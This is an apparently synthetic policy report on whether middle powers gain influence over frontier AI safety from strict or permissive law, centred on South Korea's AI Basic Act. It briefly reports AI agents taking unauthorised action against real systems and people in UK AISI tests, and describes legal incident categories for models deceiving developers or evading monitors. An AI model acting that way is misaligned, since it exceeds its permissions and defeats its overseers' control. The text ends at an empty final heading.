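# Do middle powers gain more influence over AI safety from permissive or from strict AI law?

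## Which countries are being compared, and how strict are their AI rules?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because AI systems act against their makers' intentions. Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. Other companies build products on it, so a dangerous ability in the model can turn up in all of those products.

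*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those at or near the state of the art, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. For a fixed cut-off, it uses the threshold in Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, which is more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations in training, the process by which a model learns from data. A compute threshold is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

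Training the most capable AI models costs so much that few companies attempt it. The leaders, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based in the United States, and their nearest rivals are Chinese. Banks, hospitals and governments elsewhere also use these models, and South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the UK each want some say in how developers keep them safe. South Korea passed a binding law, and Japan passed a law without penalties. Singapore offers tests and agreements, Canada's AI bill failed in parliament, and the UK tests models with the developers' consent.

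### What developers do about safety, and what governments can check

Most of what these governments want to influence is how developers test and safeguard their models. Developers test a model to find out what it can do, ideally before the public or customers can use it (pre-release testing), and sometimes they let outsiders test it too. Some testers attack the model as a hostile user would (red-teaming). Others run "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example towards building a biological weapon. Depending on the results, the developer adds safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who gets access.

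Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangers they test for and what they do if they find them.

In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two frontier developers each reported that AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

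AISI is a government safety institute that tests advanced AI models. It examines what frontier models can do, red-teams them, runs uplift tests and tries to break their safeguards. Developers choose which models to submit, and no statute gives AISI a mandate. If it finds a problem, it can tell the company and publish its findings, but it cannot order a change. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada have institutes too, and Schwab and colleagues found none with enforcement powers. Of the eleven jurisdictions in their study with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one with such powers, the European AI Office, which is also a regulator.

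### What makes a country a middle power

The term "middle power" comes from the study of diplomacy, where scholars have never agreed on what it means. Some define it by military and economic weight, some by regional influence or conduct in international bodies, and some consider how a state describes itself. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. Anton Leicht, an analyst who has written widely on these countries, uses it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

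In this comparison, a middle power is an advanced economy outside the US and China that hosts no company training frontier models. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth requirement because it excludes countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They define a middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but has enough of a market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how others deploy models. The choice of definition matters little here, since all five countries compared are rich.

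Canada and France only just belong among the five middle powers. Schwab and colleagues ask whether any developer headquartered in a country had, by published outside estimates, trained a model above California's computing-power threshold by 30 July 2026. Canada is home to Cohere, which trains and releases its own general-purpose models, and France is home to Mistral AI. Neither company had crossed the threshold. Each country's status therefore rests on estimates of computing power, and one much larger training run by a company based there would change it.

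The UK is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Read literally, the headquarters test would make the UK host to a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues class it as a middle power anyway. The best argument for doing so is that Google, which is based in California, owns DeepMind and can overrule it on what to train and when to release. Still, the UK has jurisdiction over DeepMind's offices and staff, while South Korea and Japan have no comparable power over a frontier developer. Any influence the UK turns out to have may come partly from that jurisdiction.

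Safety is also only part of what these governments want from AI. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, sets out four strategies for middle powers: specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with one of the two superpowers, pool sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. All four are meant to give a country control over its own use of AI. A government can gain that control without affecting how an American company tests its next model.

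### Strict and permissive are ends of a scale

In this report, strict rules are legal duties on those who build or supply AI models, which an authority can enforce with penalties, usually fines. Permissive rules are guidance, laws that only promote AI, and voluntary agreements. Guidance sets out in writing what a government thinks companies should do, and a company that ignores it has normally broken no law. Under a voluntary agreement, a company promises something to a government, but it can decline at the start or withdraw later. These agreements usually take the form of a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intended cooperation that normally creates no enforceable duty.

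Real countries fall between permissive and strict, and the legal form of a country's rules is a poor guide to how strict they are. South Korea has the strictest law of the five on paper, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* says the ministry in charge planned to delay fines for at least a year and to open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The privacy association IAPP titled its article on the law *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

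Japanese ministries issue guidance without legal force, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand it to mean "obey". Companies comply because they want to win government contracts and stay on good terms with the ministry. This account comes from one anonymous interviewee, and it may apply better to Japanese telecoms suppliers than to a developer in San Francisco. It still shows that companies can be under pressure to follow guidance even when there is no penalty for ignoring it.

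Whom a rule binds also matters. Schwab and colleagues count twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI in the UK and eight in South Korea. All twelve British provisions are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the company that provides a model. South Korea's eight provisions therefore matter more for influence over frontier developers.

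### What the mapping study measured

Those counts come from the broadest comparison so far of what middle powers have put into their rules. Schwab and colleagues, five researchers at the AI governance programme of Arcadia Impact and at The Future Society, a think tank, published it as a working paper in August 2026. They covered nineteen countries and the EU, and read laws, decrees, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas:

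- duties to assess systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole sector or society
- evaluation of models and systems, and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, along with any monitoring that would catch a breach
- reporting of serious incidents

To be included, a document had to define general-purpose AI (or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI) or contain provisions aimed at its particular risks. Each relevant section of a document usually became one record. The researchers noted who has the duty, how firmly it is worded, the document's legal form and the consequences of ignoring the duty. If a full search of a country found nothing in a subject area, they recorded the absence as a finding. An AI model made the first pass over most of the texts, a researcher checked every entry against the original, and outside experts reviewed the results for each country.

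The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding ones and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Japan has 25 provisions, none of them binding. The count does not include Japan's 2025 AI law, presumably because that law deals with AI in general.

Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, the area closest to the work of safety institutes, six are binding. Ninety of the 136 allow the party being tested to run the tests itself. Most provisions name a kind of test but don't define a passing result. Rules on incidents are even more limited. Outside the EU, no model provider has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

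The paper contradicts itself on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The abstract says none does, but the body lists two binding evaluation provisions that apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act, and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's act.

The act's table of contents is some evidence for the abstract. In the English version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification", while the headings of Articles 31 and 32 begin with "Obligation". This suggests that Article 30 does not impose a duty, though a heading is weak evidence of what an article requires.

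Article 32 of South Korea's AI law looks like the better candidate for a duty to evaluate models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it requires companies whose AI systems exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the ministry. Developers would probably have to test a frontier model to do this, but the article as described prescribes no particular test. The safest reading is that South Korea legally requires frontier developers to assess risk, and that only the EU legally requires them to evaluate a model in a specified way.

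The study has limits that bear directly on the question of influence. Schwab and colleagues coded what texts require, but did not observe whether companies comply, whether anyone files the reports, or whether authorities act on them. They also left out defence, national security and voluntary commitments by industry. Voluntary commitments are much of what a permissive government has to work with, so a country could look weak in this data even if companies voluntarily showed its government every frontier model a month before release.

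The rankings have some smaller limitations. Their categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well, as the paper acknowledges. Counting provisions measures how much a country has written on a subject, not how strict its rules are. Nobody on the team read Korean well, so the entries for South Korea rely on machine-assisted translation with expert checks.

The table compares the five countries' AI rules. The entries under "whom it binds" and "penalty" concern companies that build general-purpose models. Several of the countries also have binding rules for others, such as online platforms.

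| Country | Main instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds | Penalty | Testing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (also translated "Framework Act") and its Enforcement Decree, in force since 22 January 2026 | Binding law | Companies that develop AI or build it into products, including foreign ones whose activity affects the Korean market | Fines up to 30 million won (about $21,000), after a grace period of at least a year | AI Safety Institute |
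| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025, plus ministry guidelines | Law without penalties; guidelines without legal force | No developer, except through conditions on sales to the government | None | AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) and the AI Verify testing framework | Guidance | No developer | None | AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Voluntary code on generative AI | Voluntary commitment | Companies that sign; the major frontier developers have not | None | Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, formerly the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
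| UK | No general AI law; AISI tests models by agreement | Voluntary agreement | No developer | None | AI Security Institute (AISI) |

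## How could strict or permissive rules give a government influence over frontier safety?

Few binding rules apply to the companies that train frontier models, but that doesn't show which governments have changed a developer's behavior. A government can see a model early (access), get the model altered (change), compel a practice (obligation), or have its practice adopted by companies and other countries (spread). A country might do well on one of these and badly on the others.

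### What would count as evidence

Good evidence of access is a named model, a date before release, and a description of what the testers could do. A memorandum of understanding alone is weaker evidence. Black-box testers can only send prompts and read the answers, white-box testers can inspect the model's inner workings, and grey-box testers have something in between. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) that every evaluation summary state which kind of access the testers had. Without that detail, a developer can use "pre-release testing" to mean either an afternoon at a chat window or a month with the model's internals.

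The most convincing evidence that a government's testing has changed a developer's safeguards is a repeated test. The testers find a way round a safeguard, the developer repairs it, and the same attack then fails. A developer's statement that outside testing "informed" its safeguards is some evidence, but it could mean anything from a redesign to a reworded warning.

Obligation requires a duty in force that covers frontier developers, an authority that can punish a breach, and some sign of compliance, such as a company's report. Rules often lack one of these. Only three of the provisions Schwab and colleagues collected set both a deadline for reporting an incident and a consequence for missing it.

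In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, distinguishes two ways one jurisdiction's rules can spread. They spread de facto when companies apply them to their business worldwide, and de jure when other governments write them into their own law. Either can happen without the other.

Even good evidence of one of these four can mislead, because the developer might have done the same thing anyway. Leading developers adopted many safety practices before any law required them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares those practices with a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign and follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Where a company already did what the draft described, the Code can't be credited with the practice, though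 it may make the practice harder to abandon.

It also matters whether the influence lasts when the developer or Washington changes its mind. A developer can end voluntary access with an email. A law is harder to escape, but officials can stop enforcing it or legislators can postpone it. *The Washington Effect*, from the think tank CEPA, describes European leaders calling for a pause to the AI Act while the Trump administration pushed for light oversight at home. The same administration had already revoked a Biden-era safety mandate, so even American rules for American developers can disappear after an election.

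### Why strict rules might work

The case for strictness rests mostly on the Brussels effect, Bradford's name for the way EU rules become worldwide standards without any treaty. A foreign company changes its product to keep its European customers, then finds it cheaper to sell the changed product everywhere. Bradford argues that this takes five conditions:

- A large market. What counts is how much the company depends on it. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers adjusted.
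- Regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and resources to enforce rules and the authority to impose sanctions, including shutting a company out of the market.
- A preference for strict standards. A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too, so the strictest rule is the one that travels.
- Targets that can't move. Consumers stay where they are, while capital and company headquarters can go elsewhere.
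- Products or conduct that a company can't sensibly divide between markets.

If the first four conditions hold, a government can make foreign companies comply within its own borders, but its rule takes effect worldwide only if the fifth also holds.

None of the five middle powers obviously meets all of these conditions on its own. Bradford counted Japan among the few economies big enough to use market access as leverage, but Japan has chosen not to write strict rules for developers. South Korea has written strict rules, but its market is smaller and its fines are small. The UK's authority over Google DeepMind depends partly on the company's offices and researchers, which could leave the country, unlike its British customers. Regulatory capacity is limited nearly everywhere. Schwab and colleagues recorded 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, of which only nine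 were dedicated AI regulators.

The EU is a much better candidate. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted a de facto effect for parts of the AI Act, because the European market is large and multinational companies supply much of it. It also said the effect could fail if compliance made AI products more expensive or less useful and customers bought much less as a result, because companies would then have less reason to stay in the European market. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged the effect less apparent for AI than it had been for online shopping and social media.

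Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's study, described in *Burying the Brussels Effect*, found that Peru already had AI laws modelled on the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill has since failed. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025), Crum concludes that the Act's impact abroad better fits "experimentalist governance", in which, roughly, jurisdictions try out their own versions and learn from one another. Both findings are evidence against a de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments adopt EU-style laws. They are weaker evidence about what developers do, because in Bradford's account companies often follow a European rule worldwide while their own governments keep a laxer one.

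### Can a developer comply in one country only?

Bradford describes several reasons why a company might be unable to divide its business by country. The reason can be economic, as when Dow Chemical announced that it would make all its chemicals to the EU standard, wherever it sold them. It can be legal, as when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. American authorities had approved the deal, but two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Or it can be technical, as when Google couldn't easily separate European data from the rest. Other parts of a business are easier to divide. Film distributors gave DVDs different region codes, and an employer can pay a different minimum wage in each country.

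Schwab and colleagues report an argument Christoph made in April 2026 that AI compliance is mostly divisible, meaning that developers can meet stricter rules in one market without applying them elsewhere. To meet the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. AI developers can use the same trained model everywhere and vary only the documents around it. They can give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with the model, which they have already paid for.

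Schwab and colleagues contrast this with Iradukunda's 2025 argument that the EU's Code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising models for each market costs too much.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they appear to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules may eventually require changes to the model, provided that regulators specify them early enough. Iradukunda's claim covers only signatories. They still differ on how much of the Code already affects the model itself, and the answer probably varies by safeguard. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering and cleaning training data as one way to reduce an unacceptable risk. A developer that removed material on dangerous pathogens to comply in Europe would have to train a second model to sell an unfiltered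 one elsewhere, which would rarely be worth it. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs run outside the model, so a developer can switch them on by country. Training a model to refuse requests falls in between, because a developer could keep two variants of one model if it were willing to maintain and test both.

When a country requires testing, a developer can send the report to that country's ministry alone, but what it learns from the tests applies wherever it sells the same model. A Korean duty to assess risks could therefore matter in California if it uncovered something the developer had missed, though the developer would still decide what to do about it outside Korea.

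Even paperwork that developers could prepare separately for each jurisdiction can spread if it is easy to reuse. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph imagines a standard evaluation summary that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read and accept without ordering new tests. Without one, a developer might prepare five different reports for five regulators. The summary would spread a common way of reporting on tests, but each regulator would still decide what level of safety to require.

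### Why permissive rules might work better

Before release, only the developer has the model. A government could make early testing a condition of sale, but the developer might then sell there later, or not at all. The case for permissive rules is that voluntary requests get more access than requirements do. A developer has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to testers who can't fine it, and it may want help from a safety institute that knows more about weapons or hacking than it does. A developer that feels welcome may also open an office in the country, which gives officials a local contact.

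One view is that strict rules keep companies away. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that companies facing overlapping EU liability rules may rationally delay deployment because they can't predict the legal consequences of a failure. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the AI Act to slow innovation in the EU and 16 percent were considering relocating or giving up AI development.

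I wouldn't put much weight on that survey here. It measured start-ups' intentions two years before the Act became law, and a start-up that moves abroad must still follow EU rules to sell in the EU. The argument about delay is stronger, because a developer can hold back a model in one country and lose little.

The main objection to permissive rules is that countries seeking the same developer's goodwill can end up competing to demand less of it. Bradford notes that fears of such a race to the bottom have often proved exaggerated, since polluting industries did not move to lax countries in large numbers. But that evidence is least reassuring for things that move easily. Developers can put offices and data centres in another country, so a government trying to attract them is more exposed to this competition than one that regulates what its consumers can buy, because the consumers stay where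 they are.

Access that depends on a developer's goodwill can also end, because the developer may lose interest or the US government may stop it from sharing. In May 2026, Anton Leicht predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". Testers who depend on an invitation have a reason to be careful about what they publish, so it is hard for outsiders to know what an institute's silence means.

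### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show when a strict rule leads to compliance, withdrawal or indifference. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose a developer earns a yearly profit in a country that passes a rule. Complying has a local cost, such as lawyers and reports, and there may also be the cost of changing the worldwide model. Staying and complying is profitable only if the yearly profit exceeds both costs combined. The developer can also stay and ignore the rule, which carries an expected penalty equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Ignoring the rule is cheaper if that penalty is less than the cost of complying.

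In this example, the local cost is $4 million a year and changing the model costs $100 million a year. The small market yields $40 million in profit and the large one $1 billion. The weak penalty is a $10 million fine and the strong one a $600 million fine. Each has a 50 percent chance of being imposed, so their expected costs are $5 million and $300 million. The table shows what the developer has left under each choice, in millions of dollars. Leaving the market always yields zero.

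| Market and rule | Expected penalty | Comply | Ignore | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, must change the model | 5 | −64 | 35 | Ignore |
| Small, must change the model | 300 | −64 | −260 | Leave |
| Large, must change the model | 5 | 896 | 995 | Ignore |
| Large, must change the model | 300 | 896 | 700 | Comply |
| Small, must file a report only | 5 | 36 | 35 | Comply |

The small country can't get the model changed at any level of penalty, because the developer will ignore the rule if the fine is small and leave the country if it is large. Threatening to ban the product doesn't help much either, because the developer would lose at most the $40 million it earns there. The small country can get a divisible duty, in the form of a report that costs less to file than the fine for not filing it. This counts as an obligation in the sense used here, but it doesn't change the model.

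A large market isn't enough, as the third row shows. The government also has to be willing to impose a penalty large enough to matter to the developer. And if the developer could maintain a separate version for that country for $30 million a year, it would do that and keep $966 million. It would then offer the stricter model only in that country.

A small country can make up for its size in two ways. It can copy a rule that a larger market already enforces. The developer has then already changed its model and has only the $4 million left to pay, so it would probably comply, but the country couldn't claim to have caused the change. Or it can act with other small countries. Suppose five adopt the same rule, each with an expected penalty of $30 million. If only one had the rule, the developer would ignore it, because it would still keep $10 million. With all five, the developer keeps $50 million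 by ignoring the rule and $80 million by complying, because it pays for the model change only once.

That requires the five to regulate the same models, but existing laws differ in which models they cover. According to Schwab and colleagues, the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions to be covered.

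The example leaves out that developers also care about reputation and government contracts, and that nobody outside the companies knows what changing a model would cost. The most important omission is that a developer can ask Washington to threaten the country in return, which would give the government a reason to back down regardless of the size of its market.

### Leicht's case against trying

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers can't shape how frontier models are developed, and that both they and the cause of AI safety are worse off when they try.

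Leicht accepts that developers can't feasibly build wholly separate products for a vital market, so conditions for selling there in effect regulate development. But if a rule becomes a real burden, the developer can enlist the US administration, and Leicht doubts that the EU would enforce the rule against that pressure. Leicht thinks rules for foreign companies work best when mid-level officials settle them before politicians take notice, as happened with the GDPR. AI and foreign regulation of American technology now both get plenty of attention. Leicht writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over" and expects little to change under a Democratic president.

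Leicht also argues that the attempt does damage, because American opponents can dismiss safety measures as European imports, and governments at home stop listening to advocates who want to use scarce leverage over the US for a global cause. Leicht thinks those advocates should help their countries resist AI misuse and cope with lost jobs and revenue. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) propose that governments instead compete to adapt frontier AI well for public services and the economy.

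One reply is that middle powers have mostly taken this advice already. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of their rules concern how people use AI in government offices and banks and on online platforms. If so, Leicht's criticism applies mainly to the EU, South Korea, and campaigners who want others to follow them, and few middle powers have tested the strict approach, so its record is short.

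Defenders of the EU's Code answer the question more directly. When the Commission published the final text in July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would push frontier developers towards measurably safer practices. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) expected it to offer lessons for other governments, even as many of them moved away from binding rules. Leicht concedes that the safety chapter is a very effective tool but doubts that it adds much to California's Senate Bill 53. The disagreement is therefore largely about the two tests above, whether developers would have done the same anyway and whether the EU would hold firm under American pressure. If a developer changed a model because of the Code and kept the change after Washington objected, that would be strong evidence against Leicht's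 view.

Other critics think that middle powers have more bargaining power than Leicht allows. An essay in Forethought's newsletter claims that the US needs its allies to stay ahead of China. Allies could therefore gain leverage by hosting data centres, investing in developers, adopting AI so widely that cutting them off becomes expensive and, as a last resort, redirecting chip supplies. But they would bargain mainly for access to AI for their own economies and armies, so safety testing would have to compete for the same leverage. The plan also depends on a credible threat to turn to China, and the essay admits that selling chips there is far outside what politicians would now consider. Leicht agrees that chip-making countries have leverage, but calls using it economically suicidal. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* proposes a more modest goal of keeping enough choice and bargaining power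 that dependence doesn't become subordination. It identifies robotics and industry, rather than frontier models, as the best opening.

Tran replies with a route to influence that doesn't depend on pressure. Tran argues that because even developers can't fully explain what goes on inside their models, authority moves to whoever can credibly certify, audit and document them. Rival powers can't easily verify each other's claims, so states with links to both could do some of that work. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. This is the best theoretical case for a permissive country having influence of its own, and it avoids most of Leicht's objections, because a developer or a superpower would accept the service only if it was useful. Its weakness is that certifiers need customers, and a frontier developer that dislikes one country's test can use another's or run its own.

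## What has South Korea's binding AI law required of frontier developers?

Of the five middle powers, only South Korea has put legal duties on companies that train frontier models, so its record is the closest thing to a test of strict rules in a mid-sized market. The National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act, which merged nineteen bills, on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's entry on the *AI Basic Act* (2026). The government promulgated it the next month and gave companies a year to prepare.

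The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, published a draft Enforcement Decree in September 2025 that supplies figures the Act leaves open, including the compute threshold. The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials presented the safety duties as a world first. That overstates their novelty, since the EU had legislated for general-purpose models in 2024 and California's Senate Bill 53 came into force the same month as the Korean Act.

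Much of the law's detail is still missing. Binding ministry notices and non-binding guidelines are meant to specify what a safety assessment must contain. Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, expect the ministry to continue writing them into 2027.

### Which models does the safety duty cover?

Article 32 is the part of the Act aimed at frontier developers. Besides assessing and reducing risks, a company with a covered model must keep a system for handling safety incidents. BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes the conditions in its *Opinion on the Draft AI Safety Notice* (2026). A model must meet all of them:

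- its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in total
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and basic rights

When the Act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met these conditions. There is no public sign that it has since put any model in the category.

That result is odd because the ministry chose 10^26 partly to match the American standard, and some American models had presumably passed it by January 2026. Jie doesn't report the ministry's reasoning, but it must have relied on the two vaguer conditions or on the fact that developers seldom publish how much computation they used.

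The condition about risk is also circular. An assessment is meant to find out how dangerous a model is, but developers must do one only if the model already threatens lives or rights on a large scale. A developer could argue that its safeguards keep the model below that threshold, and the ministry would have no test results of its own to check the claim.

By August 2026 the ministry had drafted a notice on how to comply with Article 32. Under the draft, companies count all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), but may leave out computation that did not materially improve the model. A company that substantially modifies a smaller model so that it meets the conditions takes on the whole duty.

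BSA objects that such a company can't see the original developer's training data or test results, while the original developer would have no duty because its own model fell below the threshold. The objection looks sound, though fine-tuning probably uses too little computation for this to happen often. If it did happen, the duty could fall on a Korean company that adapted an American model rather than on the American developer.

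### What would a developer have to report?

The draft notice would also require a developer to tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident. The developer would then have seven days from that first report to describe its immediate response, and fifteen days to explain the cause, the damage, any remaining danger and its plan to prevent a repeat. California allows fifteen days for a first report and requires one within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

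If the ministry adopts the notice as drafted, South Korea would legally require model developers to report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found almost no binding duties on model developers. The Korean duty would have no effect until a model met the conditions of Article 32.

Neither the Act nor the draft names the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most, such as help with building weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights. An incident occurs when that risk becomes real, or when a malfunction seriously harms public safety. BSA points out that basic rights under the Korean constitution include equality, privacy and property, so a developer couldn't easily tell which errors to report. BSA also warns that developers might assess fewer risks, because any risk they listed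 could later become a reportable incident.

California's definitions are narrower and more specific. They include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the Korean draft, a developer whose model had started evading its monitors would probably have nothing to report until someone was harmed. The Korean wording is broad enough to cover a biological attack that a model made possible, but it doesn't require developers to test for that risk beforehand, the practice a safety-minded government would most want to compel.

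Members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun's *Some Ten Bills to Amend the AI Basic Act* (2026). One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, because the present law has no separate rules for them. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance.

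So far the legislature has used amendments mainly to promote AI. The law firm Shin & Kim, in its *Note on the AI Basic Act Decree* (2026), describes changes that reorganised the national AI strategy council, supported specialist staff and promoted AI in the public sector. A further amendment in October 2026 dealt with sharing training data.

### Which duties already reach foreign developers?

Article 31 requires companies, including foreign ones, to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label what it produces. Both duties apply regardless of the compute threshold. Content that people could mistake for real, such as a deepfake video, needs a clear disclosure, while an invisible marker in the file is enough for other content. Companies found even these duties hard to apply. *Gaps in Interpretation Across the AI Basic Act* (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026) reports that the ministry's support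 desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, and that 212 of them concerned transparency.

The labelling requirement matters for fraud and disinformation but does little to regulate how developers test their models. Developers can also comply by adding a notice for Korean users and leaving the product unchanged elsewhere. Little of the use of invisible markers can be attributed to the Act, because Google and OpenAI were already embedding them in generated images before the Assembly passed it.

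The local representative is the duty that produced visible action by frontier developers. Article 36 requires large foreign AI companies to name someone in Korea who answers to the government for them. The lawyer Lee Su-kyung (2026), in *What Does a Domestic Agent Do?*, explains that a company needs a representative if it meets any one of four tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
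- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for ignoring a ministry order

The representative submits the company's Article 32 safety results, asks the ministry whether a product counts as "high-impact" AI (AI used in sensitive areas such as health care or loan decisions), and helps with the duties that follow if it does. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the company is liable.

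By August 2026 only Anthropic had both named a representative and registered the choice with the ministry, according to Lee Na-yeon's *Only Anthropic Has Registered a Domestic Agent* (2026). Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delay. People in the industry told Lee that the companies already had working contacts with the ministry and didn't think the formal step was urgent. Some may also have been waiting for a bill, introduced in May, that would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to name it as their representative.

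The bill addresses a problem already seen under South Korea's separate privacy law, where sixteen foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had named a law firm or another outside company as their representative even though they had subsidiaries in the country. The privacy regulator recommended that they change this. Such a representative can receive the government's letters but may know little about how the developer tests its models. Anthropic's representative also has no Article 32 results to submit as long as no model is covered.

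It will be hard to credit the Act with any later appointments of representatives. South Korea's competition regulator is also requiring OpenAI, Google and other foreign platforms to name representatives by 21 January 2027, under a consumer protection law, as Lee Min-hyung (2026) reported in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*. A company that has to hire a representative for one regulator saves little by refusing to name one for the other.

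### How large is the fine?

The ministry can inspect companies and order them to suspend a service or take corrective action, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Jie reports that the ministry fines companies only if they ignore an order, and that the Act carries no criminal penalties. A developer could therefore wait for an order, comply then and pay no fine. An exception is failing to name a representative, which carries a flat fine of 20 million won from the first breach.

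A developer that defies an order can be fined at most 30 million won (about $20,300). The table shows this fine as a share of the company's yearly revenue, along with the time the company needs to earn that much revenue, which is the share multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. The first two rows use the revenue levels at which a company must name a representative. The third uses a hypothetical developer with revenue of $10 billion, converted at the January 2026 exchange rate.

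| Yearly revenue | Fine as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion won | 0.3% | about 26 hours |
| 1 trillion won | 0.003% | about 16 minutes |
| 14.8 trillion won ($10 billion) | 0.0002% | about 1 minute |

A serious risk assessment of a frontier model would cost far more than $20,300 in staff time alone, so the largest developers would save money by ignoring the duty.

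Companies risked no fine during the first year because of the grace period, but Anthropic registered its representative anyway. The threat of a fine therefore can't explain why Anthropic registered or why OpenAI was slower. More likely explanations are a company's wish to stay on good terms with the ministry, or how quickly its lawyers worked. This is close to the pattern in Japan, where companies follow guidance to maintain their relationship with the government, even though the Korean duty is a legal one.

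The grace period ends in January 2027. Kim Si-so (2026) reported in *Employers Ask for a Longer Grace Period Under the AI Basic Act* that the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government in December 2026 to extend it because the detailed criteria were still unsettled. Officials had said at the start that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions.

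BSA has meanwhile asked the ministry to postpone the safety notice until a study group on reforming the Act has finished. The group began work in March 2026 and includes BSA. The two requests come from different organisations, but granting both would make the law harder to enforce, because the government could cite the lack of detail as a reason not to fine anyone and the review as a reason not to supply the detail.

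### Did the Act change what developers did?

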